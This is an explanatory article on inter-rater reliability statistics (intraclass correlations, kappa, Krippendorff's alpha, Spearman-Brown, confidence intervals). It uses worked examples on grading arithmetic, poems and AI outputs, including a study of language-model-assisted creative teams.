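# Inter-rater reliability in open-ended and objective grading: intraclass correlations, their confidence intervals, and how far to trust quality scores of AI outputs

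## What it means for raters to agree

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters, working independently, score the same things. The raters might be two examiners reading one essay, two specialists reading one scan, or several people (or, lately, several language models) scoring an AI system's answers. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the first half of the twentieth century. Much of the later work on raters goes back to *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), which explained how to use the ICC when several judges rate the same targets.

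Suppose three raters, A, B and C, mark six pupils' answers to an arithmetic problem with five steps. An answer key awards one mark for each correct step.

| Arithmetic answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The same three people then score six short poems from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Poem | A | B | C | Mean |
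|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Both sets of numbers are invented. In the first, the raters differ once, on answer 5, where rater C overlooked a correct step. In the second, no two raters give any poem the same score.

Each answer or poem is an *item*, a single piece of work to be rated. A *rater* is a person or a model that scores items. The arithmetic is an *objective task* because a rater can check the answers against a key or a fixed rule. Writing a poem is an *open-ended task* because many different poems would be acceptable, and a rater has to judge how good each one is.

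Most real work is partly objective and partly open-ended. Examiners often mark essays with a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each, which settles some questions and leaves others to the reader. In a legal memo, anyone can check whether the cited cases exist, but how well the memo is argued is a matter of judgement.

### The parts of a rating

A gave poem 4 a score of 2 and B gave it a 4. Perhaps A is a harsh marker in general. Perhaps A dislikes this particular poem, or was tired when it came up. The standard statistical model keeps these explanations apart by treating every rating as a sum:

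rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item interaction + random error

In the notation of Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, the rating of item *i* by rater *j* is

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + rc_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

A's score for poem 4 shows how the sum works. The overall mean of the poem ratings, μ, is 3.0. The item effect is the item's mean minus the overall mean, which is +1 for poem 1 and 0 for poem 4. The rater effect is the rater's *severity*, the tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do. A is the most generous of the three, scoring half a point above the average, while C scores half a point below it. These terms predict a score of 3.0 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5. A actually gave 2, which leaves −1.5 to explain.

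That remainder belongs to the last two terms. The *rater-by-item interaction* is how much a rater likes or dislikes a particular item, beyond the rater's general severity. Random error is the part of a score that would change if A read the same poem again next week. We can't tell from the table how much of the −1.5 comes from each. Shrout and Fleiss point out that the two can be estimated separately only if each judge rates each target more than once, and Liljequist and colleagues merge them into a single term they call "noise".

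This merging matters little for arithmetic, where a missed step is clearly a slip. It hides more with poems, because a lasting dislike of sonnets and a bad afternoon look the same in a table of single ratings. Only the effect of the bad afternoon would average out if A graded the poems again.

Shrout and Fleiss define a target's "true score" as its mean over many repeated ratings. For a poem, the item effect therefore describes how a large pool of such raters would score it on average. This doesn't require the poem to have a true quality for raters to discover, so a reader who thinks literary merit is something else can still use the arithmetic.

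### The intraclass correlation coefficient

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is: it is the average squared distance of the numbers from their mean. Apart from the overall mean, which is a constant, each part of the sum has a variance of its own, called a *variance component*. If the parts vary independently of one another, the components add up to the total variance of the ratings. The ICC is the share of that total which comes from differences between items:

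$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{item variance}}{\text{item variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

A standard analysis of variance on the two tables gives these estimates.

| Variance component | Arithmetic | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Rater severity | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Interaction and random error | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| **ICC** | **0.97** | **0.33** |

About a third of the variance in the poem scores comes from the poems. The other two thirds comes from the raters, and nearly all of it from the interaction and random error rather than from C being strict and A being kind. (These figures count severity as error. Some forms of the ICC leave it out, which would raise the figure for the poems slightly, to 0.36.)

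In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) illustrate the same ratio with an imaginary case where the true values are known. Six people have the movement of a lower-back joint measured from X-rays. Two readings are exactly right and the other four are each off by four degrees. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. Researchers in a real study don't know the true values, so they need several ratings of each item and use the variance that the raters share in place of the true variance.

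Because item variance appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the ICC depends on which items were in the study as well as on who rated them. The arithmetic answers ranged from nearly all wrong to fully correct, while the poems' mean scores ranged only from 2 to 4. If the same raters had scored a more mixed batch of poems, with an item variance of 2.0, and had disagreed as much as before, the ICC would have been 2.0 / 3.0, or 0.67, twice the original figure. Part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.33 is therefore due to these particular twelve items, and a fair comparison of two kinds of task has to consider the error variance too.

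### Agreement, reliability and validity

People often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a review that will inform new reporting guidelines, lists this confusion among the field's remaining problems. It adopts useful definitions of both terms. *Agreement* is the degree to which scores are identical. *Reliability* is the ability of a measurement to distinguish between the people or objects measured, which the ratio of variances above measures. The wording differs somewhat between fields. The American testing standards, for example, define reliability as the consistency of scores when the same procedure is repeated.

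No two raters gave any poem the same score, so exact agreement is zero. But the scores still carry some information about the poems, because all three raters put poem 1 above poem 3 and poem 5 above poem 6.

Raters can also give nearly identical scores and still have low reliability. If each rater gives a 4 to five of six competent but unremarkable poems and a 5 to the other, and each picks a different favourite, no two scores for a poem differ by more than a point. But the scores cannot separate one poem from another, and the estimated ICC is below zero. Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative value of the basic ICC as an unlucky estimate of a quantity that cannot itself be negative. In practice, one reads it as no detectable reliability. *We need to talk about reliability*, a guide to using repeat-measurement studies in research design, makes the general point that even an extremely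 accurate measure cannot meaningfully distinguish between people whose scores are almost identical.

Whether agreement or reliability matters depends on how the scores are used. If a mark of 3 earns a certificate, agreement matters to candidates, because a strict rater could turn a pass into a fail. If a magazine wants the best two of six poems and every rater reads all six, reliability matters, because a rater who marks every poem equally low doesn't change which two score highest.

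*Validity*, by contrast, is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. If an arithmetic key contains a misprint, three careful raters who follow it will agree on nearly every mark and produce an ICC close to 1, but the marks based on the misprint will be wrong. Raters who privately settled on scoring poems by length would also agree closely, but their scores would not measure quality. No reliability coefficient can detect either problem, because it is calculated only by comparing raters' scores with one another. The risk is greater for open-ended work, which has no key that someone could later check for errors.

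### Correlation and percentage agreement

Two simpler statistics are common in reports of rating studies, and each can give a flattering picture.

The Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient, measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. Suppose rater D gives six poems the scores 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, and rater E gives them 2, 3, 4, 3, 5, 4. E is always one point higher, so the correlation is 1.0 even though the raters disagree about every poem. An ICC that counts differences in severity as error is 0.69 for the same scores.

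Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, found the same problem in real readings. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The readings correlated at 0.94, but they calculated that the small meter could be expected to read anywhere from about 80 litres a minute below the large one to 76 above it, which they judged unacceptable for clinical use. When they split the sample at 500 litres a minute, the correlations in the two halves fell to 0.88 and 0.90. They remark that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well in each half than in the whole group. The correlation had dropped because the range of readings had narrowed. The ICC is also sensitive to range, as the more mixed batch of poems showed, so replacing a correlation with an ICC solves only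 the first problem, that readings can correlate highly and still differ widely.

Percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, has a different weakness, which is that it can be high by chance. Suppose D and E each sort 100 answers into "pass" and "fail". Both expect about ten failures, and both pick their ten at random without reading anything. On average they will both pass 81 answers and both fail 1, for 82 per cent agreement. Chance agreement increases as the split between the categories becomes more uneven.

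### Coefficients for categories

Research on grading often uses coefficients that correct for this kind of luck when raters choose between categories. *Cohen's kappa*, which is for two raters, divides the agreement observed beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance, so D and E, with their 82 per cent agreement, score 0. *Fleiss's kappa* does the same for more than two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated for any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scores treated as categories, ranks or quantities. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers reach the same yes-or-no verdict on six items out of ten, yet alpha is 0.095, barely better than chance.

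All these coefficients reach 1 for perfect agreement, but they and the ICC do not share a common scale. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate twelve units from 1 to 5, with a few ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, 0.849 as evenly spaced quantities and 0.797 as quantities whose ratios matter. Alpha varies for the same ratings because each treatment changes how heavily the formula penalises a disagreement between 2 and 3 compared with one between 1 and 4.

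The choice of statistic can change the result considerably, as a medical example shows. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) uses 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour, which two experts classed as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23 of them, or 70 per cent, and the ten disagreements were all between neighbouring categories. Cohen's kappa, calculated from those counts, is 0.55. A weighted kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their distance is 0.77, because it treats a one-step difference as minor. This weighted version is the kappa closest to an ICC. It began as a measure of agreement, and statisticians later showed that it estimates reliability, which cannot be said of plain kappa.

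Vanbelle and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of such recordings and found researchers judging coefficients against fixed verbal scales, regardless of which statistic they had used. On one widely used scale, the two experts' agreement would count as "moderate" by the first kappa and "substantial" by the second.

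## Choosing and computing the coefficient

The poem scores gave an ICC of 0.33 when rater severity counted as error and 0.36 when it didn't. Other choices can change the ICC much more, as Shrout and Fleiss show with a table in which four judges each score six targets. R Documentation's *Intraclass Correlations (ICC1, ICC2, ICC3 from Shrout and Fleiss)*, a help page for the statistics language R, lists the raw scores.

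| Target | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The judges broadly agree about which targets are better, and all of them rank target 5 first or tied for first. But they disagree about how high the scores should be, and judge 2's scores average about five points lower than judge 1's.

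Six standard versions of the ICC, applied to these 24 scores, give values from 0.17 to 0.91. On Koo and Li's verbal scale, the lowest value is "poor" and the highest "excellent". Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, warn that a researcher who wants to defend a rating procedure could search for the coefficient that makes it look best. Researchers can guard against this by selecting the coefficient based on the study's design and the intended use of the scores, ideally before anyone has seen the results. This involves four choices.

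### Who rates what

In a *crossed design*, every rater scores every item, as the four judges did here. Because each rater's average covers the same items, an analyst can separate severity from the rest of the disagreement. Textbooks call this a two-way design because the scores vary by item and by rater.

At the other extreme, each item has its own raters. An online platform might send each poem to three people who score no other poem. If a poem gets low marks, its readers may have been strict, or they may have disliked that poem in particular, and the data can't distinguish the two. This is a one-way design, and it has no distinction between agreement and consistency. The same limit applies if every rater scored every poem but the platform didn't record who gave which score.

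Partly overlapping designs fall between the two: each rater scores some of the items, and many items share a rater. Evaluations of AI outputs often use such designs because few people can read thousands of answers. They need their own formula, which comes after the simpler ones.

Every design needs two or more raters on at least some items, because a single score per item can't separate a harsh rater from a weak item. Ten Hove and colleagues put the practical minimum for an accurate estimate at three raters per item.

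### Absolute agreement or consistency

An ICC for *absolute agreement* counts differences in rater severity as error, while an ICC for *consistency* ignores them. Agreement suits scores judged against a fixed pass mark, as with the certificate earlier, and consistency suits rankings, correlations and comparisons of groups.

Ten Hove and colleagues discuss real studies of both kinds. In one, researchers developed an instrument for rating how well trainee clinicians talk to patients about planning their future care. The score is used to judge whether a trainee's skills are sufficient, so an agreement coefficient is needed. In another, researchers rated the emotional distance between pupil and teacher in children's drawings and used the ratings to predict the children's behaviour. The predictions would be just as good if every rating rose by a point, so a consistency coefficient is enough.

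An example about intelligence tests shows what the two coefficients respond to. It comes from McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, and the manual entry for Stata's *icc* command reworks it. Ten adopted children and their biological mothers have IQ scores, in three versions of the data that differ only in how far the mothers' average lies below the children's. The gap is 3, 9 or 15 points. The consistency ICC is 0.71 in all three versions, while the agreement ICC falls from 0.72 to 0.62 to 0.49. (Agreement is normally the lower of the two. It comes out a hair higher at 3 points because so small a gap produces a slightly negative estimate of the variance in severity.)

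Bartko argued in 1976 that consistency is never an appropriate idea of reliability for raters, which would leave agreement as the only choice. Shrout and Fleiss reply with a counterexample. Suppose one judge, or the mean of one panel, supplies every score in a study, and the researcher then correlates those scores with something else. The judges' severity shifts every score equally, so it cannot affect the correlation, but an agreement coefficient would still count it as error. This seems right, but it depends on the same judges scoring everything. If half the items went to a strict judge and the other half to a lenient one, severity would affect the correlation.

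The analysis can sometimes restore protection against differences in judges' severity. Suppose each judge rates some items from every group in a comparison, for example answers from two AI systems. Comparing the systems within each judge's own scores, then averaging those differences across judges, removes the noise that severity would add if all the scores were pooled.

### One rater or the mean of several

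A *single-rater ICC* is the reliability of one rater's score. An *average-rater ICC* is the reliability of the mean score of *k* raters, and it is higher because the raters' errors partly cancel out.

The coefficient should match the number of raters whose scores will be averaged in practice, regardless of how many took part in the reliability study. The study of trainee clinicians used six raters, with two for each trainee, but in practice one rater will assess each trainee, so the single-rater figure is the relevant one. An examination board that always averages three markers needs the figure for a mean of three.

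Shrout and Fleiss observe that the mean rating is only occasionally the natural thing to study, as when a hospital team makes decisions together. More often, researchers average ratings because individual ones are too unreliable to use.

### Random or fixed raters

Raters are *random*, in the statistical sense, if they stand for a wider pool of people who could have done the same job, and *fixed* if they are the only raters of interest.

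This last choice, whether to treat raters as random or fixed, does not change the coefficient's value. The R help page quotes McGraw and Wong, who write that the distinction matters for "the interpretation, but not calculation, of an ICC". A researcher who treats raters as random may expect similar reliability from other raters of the same kind, whereas treating them as fixed limits the result to the raters in the study. Researchers disagree about whether raters should ever be treated as fixed.

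### The formulas

Let *I* be the variance between items, *S* the variance in rater severity, and *E* the residual variance, which combines the rater-by-item interaction with random error. Every form of the ICC has *I* in the numerator, and the forms differ in which terms are added to *I* in the denominator.

| Design and definition | Score used | Formula | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
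| Separate raters for each item | One rater | *I* / (*I* + *S* + *E*) | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) |
| Separate raters for each item | Mean of *k* | *I* / (*I* + (*S* + *E*)/*k*) | ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) |
| Crossed, absolute agreement | One rater | *I* / (*I* + *S* + *E*) | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) |
| Crossed, absolute agreement | Mean of *k* | *I* / (*I* + (*S* + *E*)/*k*) | ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) |
| Crossed, consistency | One rater | *I* / (*I* + *E*) | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) |
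| Crossed, consistency | Mean of *k* | *I* / (*I* + *E*/*k*) | ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) |

The formulas for separate raters are the same as those for absolute agreement. But in a one-way design, an analyst can estimate only the sum *S* + *E*, and has to estimate *I* differently.

In the older names, the 3 in ICC(3,1) stands for both fixed raters and consistency, although a researcher can want consistency from random raters or agreement from fixed ones. Ten Hove and colleagues find methodological articles that still confuse the two distinctions. The newer names avoid this by using A for agreement and C for consistency. McGraw and Wong list ten forms, but four have the same values as others and differ only in interpretation. The statistics program SPSS follows their scheme, so its "two-way mixed, consistency, single measure" is ICC(3,1) in the older names.

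### Working the example

The calculation starts from four *mean squares*, the standard output of an analysis of variance. For the six targets and four judges, they are as follows.

- The variance of the six target means, multiplied by the number of judges, is 11.24 (between targets).
- The variance of the four judge means, multiplied by the number of targets, is 32.49 (between judges).
- The average variance of the four scores within a target is 6.26 (within targets).
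- The variance left over after removing both target means and judge means is 1.02 (residual).

Each mean square mixes several components, so the next step is to unmix them. The residual is an estimate of *E* alone. A target's mean differs from other targets' means because of real differences between targets and because of residual error, which averaging over four judges cuts to a quarter. Severity plays no part, since the same four judges scored every target. The variance of the target means therefore estimates *I* + *E*/4, and multiplying by four gives 4*I* + *E*. By the same reasoning, the mean square between judges estimates 6*S* + *E*. Hence

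$$I = \frac{11.24 - 1.02}{4} = 2.56, \qquad S = \frac{32.49 - 1.02}{6} = 5.24, \qquad E = 1.02$$

Severity accounts for 59 per cent of the total variance of 8.82, and the targets for only 29 per cent.

In a one-way analysis, the within-target mean square of 6.26 takes the place of the residual, because the analyst is supposed not to know which judge gave which score. The estimate of *I* falls to (11.24 − 6.26)/4 = 1.24. All six coefficients follow. (The values come from unrounded components.)

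| Form | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | 1.24 / (1.24 + 6.26) | 0.17 |
| ICC(2,1) | 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02) | 0.29 |
| ICC(3,1) | 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02) | 0.71 |
| ICC(1,4) | 1.24 / (1.24 + 6.26/4) | 0.44 |
| ICC(2,4) | 2.56 / (2.56 + 6.26/4) | 0.62 |
| ICC(3,4) | 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02/4) | 0.91 |

Two choices account for most of the difference between 0.17 and 0.91. Ignoring differences in severity between judges raises the single-judge coefficient from 0.29 to 0.71, because the judges differ greatly in severity but little in how they order the targets. Averaging the four judges' scores then raises it to 0.91. Both choices are legitimate for some uses of the scores.

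The 0.17 is different, because it comes from applying a formula to the wrong design. The one-way formula subtracts 6.26 from the between-target mean square on the assumption that severity has inflated it. In a crossed design it hasn't, so the formula subtracts too much. Liljequist and colleagues work out the consequence: in the notation used here, the one-way formula for a single rater, applied to crossed data, estimates

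$$\frac{I - S/k}{I + S + E - S/k}$$

which equals neither the agreement ICC nor the consistency ICC. If each target really had been scored by its own four judges, drawn from a pool with the same components, the between-target mean square would have been around 4 × 2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02 = 16.5, and the one-way formula would have given about 0.29, the same as ICC(2,1).

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three single-rater forms as a check. If they are nearly equal, the differences in severity between judges are negligible. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, those differences matter, and a report should give both coefficients. A formal test divides the mean square between judges by the residual mean square. The ratio should be near 1 if the judges are equally severe, and here it is about 32. With many items, the test will also detect differences too small to matter,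 so the size of *S* is a better guide.

The example is also useful for testing software and formulas copied from articles. Stata reproduces all six values. Koo and Li's formula for the one-way, single-rater version has *k* + 1 where it should have *k* − 1, which would give 0.12 instead of 0.17. R Documentation wrongly includes severity in the component formula for ICC(3,1), which would give 0.29 instead of 0.71, although the mean-square formula printed beneath it is correct.

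### Going from one rater to several, and back

The single-rater and average-rater values in each row of formulas are two views of the same components, so either can be converted into the other. Let ρ be the single-rater ICC, and choose units in which one rating has a total variance of 1. Item variance is then ρ and error variance is 1 − ρ. Averaging *k* independent ratings leaves the item variance alone and divides the error variance by *k*, which gives

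$$\rho_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the *Spearman-Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It assumes that added raters resemble the existing ones and work independently. It predicts these reliabilities for larger panels from the two single-judge values in the example.

| Number of judges | Absolute agreement | Consistency |
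|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 23 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The first few judges raise the agreement figure most. Going from one judge to four raises it by 0.33, and going from ten to 23 raises it by only 0.10.

Solving the formula for the number of raters tells a planner how many a study needs to reach a target reliability ρ*:

$$m = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho^*)}$$

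For a target reliability of 0.90, the agreement value of 0.29 gives 22.1, so the study needs 23 judges. The consistency value of 0.71 gives 3.6, which rounds up to four. If the same panel can score everything and nobody needs to compare the scores with a fixed standard, the study can use four judges, 19 fewer.

Rounding the coefficient too early can distort the answer. Stata's manual solves the same problem with the one-way coefficient rounded to 0.17 and gets 44 judges, whereas the unrounded 0.1657 gives 46. The pilot coefficient is also an estimate, which adds more uncertainty than rounding does, so Shrout and Fleiss advise planners to put the lower end of its confidence interval into the formula.

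In reverse, the formula recovers the single-rater value from a published average:

$$\rho = \frac{\rho_k}{k - (k-1)\rho_k}$$

A reader can convert a published average-rater ICC to a single-rater ICC knowing only the number of judges, *k*. For example, an average-rater ICC of 0.62 from four judges corresponds to a single-rater ICC of 0.62 / (4 − 3 × 0.62) = 0.29.

### The dispute over fixed raters

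Koo and Li allow researchers to treat raters as fixed when the selected raters are the only ones of interest. They add that the result then does not generalize to other raters, even those with the same training, which makes this model less common in studies of inter-rater reliability. Shrout and Fleiss similarly note that most investigators want to show that a variety of judges could use their scale, but that judges can properly be treated as fixed in a study where one panel does all the rating.

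Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should rarely, if ever, treat raters as fixed. Raters are fixed in the strict sense only if the study includes every possible rater, but raters in real studies nearly always come from a larger pool of people who could have received the same training. Every rater would also have to score every item, which few studies can arrange. Their most fundamental objection is that an ICC is used to generalise from a sample of raters to a population, and it is unclear what that generalisation means if the sample already is the population.

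They then consider the cases that seem to favour treating raters as fixed. Raters whom a researcher recruited because they were available are still a sample from a wider pool, since a repeat of the study would use different people. They are a poor sample, but that is a separate problem. Two parents rating their own child are irreplaceable, but nobody wants to generalise from them to other raters, so inter-rater reliability does not apply. They count even the judges of the US Supreme Court as random, because the membership changes, though slowly, and other candidates exist.

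For a single rater, the dispute mostly doesn't matter, because the coefficient comes out the same either way. The traditional fixed model requires each item's interactions to add up to zero across the raters, so if one rater likes an item unusually well, the others together must like it correspondingly less. This makes the interactions negatively correlated between raters, and the true ICC in that model can fall below zero. Liljequist and colleagues call the requirement artificial from an experimental point of view, and they arrive at the same formulas without it.

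The choice matters for the mean of a panel. If these four judges are the only ones who count, their lasting likes and dislikes are part of the panel's verdict, and by definition they cancel out of its mean. Only random error remains, and its size can't be estimated from single ratings, so this table isn't enough to calculate the reliability of a fixed panel's mean. Shrout and Fleiss offer ICC(3,k) only on the assumption that there is no interaction. If half of the residual were interaction, the reliability of this fixed panel's mean would be about 0.95, rather than the 0.91 in the table.

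That assumption is least believable for open-ended work, where raters' tastes differ. To find out how well a particular panel would reproduce its own verdict, a researcher should ask the raters to score some items twice.

For most rating studies, ten Hove and colleagues give the safer advice. People who use a published reliability figure usually want to apply it to other raters, and treating the raters as random makes the researcher justify that generalization. Treating them as fixed, as Koo and Li allow, is harmless if the report claims nothing about anyone outside the panel.

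### Partly overlapping raters

In a crossed design, severity drops out of comparisons between items because every item faces the same raters. With partial overlap, it drops out only in part. One answer may happen to draw two lenient raters and another a lenient and a strict one. The consistency coefficient must therefore keep some of the severity variance as error. Ten Hove and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in measurement theory, give the formula as

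$$\text{ICC}(Q,\hat{k}) = \frac{I}{I + qS + E/\hat{k}}$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the harmonic mean of the number of raters per item, which is the number of items divided by the sum of 1/(number of raters) over all items. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to items with few raters. In a study of parenting that ten Hove and colleagues describe, the same four raters scored about a fifth of the parents, and a single rater scored each of the rest. The ordinary mean is 1.6 raters per parent, but the harmonic mean is 1.18.

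The quantity *q* measures how little the raters overlap from item to item. It equals 1/$\hat{k}$ minus the average, over all pairs of items, of the number of raters the two items share divided by the product of their numbers of raters. The formula reduces to the one for ordinary consistency when every rater scores every item (*q* = 0), and to the one for absolute agreement when no two items share a rater (*q* = 1/$\hat{k}$).

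Suppose that in the earlier example each of the six targets goes to a different pair of judges, since four judges can form six pairs. Each target then shares one judge with four of the others and none with the fifth. The average of (shared judges)/(2 × 2) is 0.2, so *q* is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With the same variance components as before, the error variance is 0.3 × 5.24 + 1.02/2 = 2.08, and the ICC is 0.55.

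| Two judges per target | ICC for comparing targets |
|---|---|
| The same two judges for every target | 0.83 |
| A different pair from the four for each target | 0.55 |
| No judge in common between any two targets | 0.45 |

The rows have the same amount of rating and differ only in how judges are assigned to targets. By contrast, the overlap does not affect an absolute-agreement coefficient, because differences in judges' severity count fully as error no matter which judge scores which target.

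The organiser of such a study must record which rater gave each score and ensure that raters share enough items for an analyst to tell a strict rater from one who happened to receive weak work. In the parenting study, only the parents with four raters, a fifth of the total, could supply that information. In a comparison of AI systems, the organiser should also assign answers to raters at random. Otherwise, a system whose answers go mostly to strict raters will look worse than it is.

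The usual software can fail without warning when scores are missing. Stata's command for intraclass correlations drops every answer that lacks a score from any of the raters. If eight people shared the rating of a collection, with three rating each answer, it would discard the entire collection. In 2022, ten Hove and colleagues found no ready-made program for incomplete designs and published their own R code. It estimates the variance components with a mixed model, a regression that includes answers and raters as sources of random variation and can handle missing scores.

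### Severity in a recent study of AI and creative teams

*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much can depend on the form of the coefficient. In the study, 148 three-person teams proposed products that combine two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Some teams had access to a language model, at different stages of the work, and others had none. Four raters who did not know which team had written each proposal then scored them all for creativity, mainly on seven-point scales.

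The raters differed widely in severity, with average scores ranging from 3.05 for the strictest to 5.36 for the most generous. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03, which would normally suggest the scores were worthless. The agreement ICC was 0.17 for one rater and 0.44 for the mean of four. Yet the raters agreed a fair amount about which teams did well. Huang and colleagues compared whole-team scores between pairs of raters and found correlations from 0.35 to 0.55.

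The variance components explain how both can be true. A mixed model of the scores for individual proposals gave a variance of 0.208 between teams, 0.084 between proposals from the same team, 1.089 between raters (differences in severity) and 0.629 for the residual. The first two sum to an item variance of 0.292, while severity makes up 54 per cent of the total variance. The components imply an agreement ICC of 0.15 for one rater and 0.40 for the mean of four. These are a little below the published values because the model first removes differences between the experimental conditions and between the design tasks. Without the severity variance, the ICCs are 0.32 and 0.65.

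Alpha is lower still because its formula ignores who gave each score, which puts it close to the one-way ICC. (For the six targets and four judges, alpha is 0.15 and the one-way ICC is 0.17.) With the new components, the expression from Liljequist and colleagues gives a one-way ICC of 0.01, near the published alpha. Both coefficients describe a crossed study poorly when raters differ greatly in severity.

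In the experiment's main result, teams that had the language model while searching for ideas scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it only while selecting them. Each of the four raters separately gave the early-access teams the higher average. Since all four scored the teams in both groups, differences in their severity cancel out, and a consistency coefficient fits this comparison better than the agreement coefficient that Huang and colleagues report. A coefficient of 0.65 still means that about a third of the variance in a proposal's average score is noise.

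The crossed design, in which all four raters scored every proposal, kept differences in rater severity from biasing the comparison. If each proposal had gone to just one rater, a team assigned the most generous rater would have gained 2.3 points over a team assigned the strictest, more than six times the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

### Signs of a wrong choice

The most common warning sign is an ICC reported without its form, such as "ICC = 0.91". *Intraclass correlation coefficients (2017)*, a guide for health researchers, reports that many published ICCs come with too little detail. Koo and Li ask authors to state the software, the model, whether the figure describes one rater or a mean, and whether it measures agreement or consistency. Without these details, readers can't rule out that the 0.91 comes from data whose single-judge agreement is 0.29, as it does in the example.

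Sometimes the form a report names doesn't fit how the coefficient is used. A consistency coefficient cannot support a pass mark, and it is too high if different items had different raters. A one-way coefficient for a crossed study is usually too low. A "two-way mixed" model treats the raters as fixed, so it cannot support a claim about trained raters in general, which requires random raters. If the analysis covers fewer items than the study collected, the software may have dropped the incomplete ones.

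Research teams often have raters discuss their scores and settle large differences. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that an ICC computed from the settled scores no longer measures reliability, because the ratings are no longer independent. The discussion can reveal why raters disagree, but researchers should compute the ICC from the scores raters gave beforehand.

The most misleading error is to quote the reliability of the raters' average as if it described one rater. Shrout and Fleiss cite a 1972 study by Bayes on how interpersonal warmth relates to nonverbal behaviour. Thirty observers rated the warmth of 15 people, and Bayes reported a reliability of 0.90. That figure was correct for the analysis, which used the mean of all 30 ratings. But Bayes then drew conclusions about how a single observer perceives warmth without reporting the reliability of a single observer, which was below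 0.30 (about 0.23 by the Spearman-Brown formula).

The same mistake is easy to make with AI outputs. Suppose five people rate a pilot set of chatbot answers and the mean of their scores has an ICC of 0.80. Because of this result, the organisers give each remaining answer to only one rater. The reliability of those scores is 0.80 / (5 − 4 × 0.80), or 0.44. Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting the ICCs for both the mean and a single rater whenever the analysis uses means and the conclusions concern individual raters.

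## Reading the confidence interval and its lower bound

An ICC from a study is an estimate. If Shrout and Fleiss's four judges had scored six other targets, or four other judges had scored the same six, the coefficients would have been different. The *true ICC* is the value that the same rating procedure would give across the whole population of items and, if the result is meant to apply to other raters, the whole population of raters. A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true ICC that fit the data reasonably well, and its lower end is the *lower bound*.

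### What the 95 per cent refers to

If many teams repeated a study with fresh items and raters, and each computed a 95 per cent confidence interval by the same method, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true ICC. No team could tell from its own interval whether that interval contained the true value.

In Koo and Li's example, three raters measure 30 subjects, and the single-rater ICC is 0.932 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.879 to 0.965. They take this to mean that the true ICC has a 95 per cent chance of lying between those two numbers. This is a common misreading, because the 95 per cent describes how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true ICC if the study were repeated many times.

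A particular 95 per cent interval does not always have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true ICC. In a one-way design, the true ICC cannot be negative, but the usual formula can produce negative bounds. If the true ICC is exactly zero, one interval in 40 will lie entirely below zero and so cannot contain the true value. Putting a probability on the true value requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated view of how likely each value was before the study.

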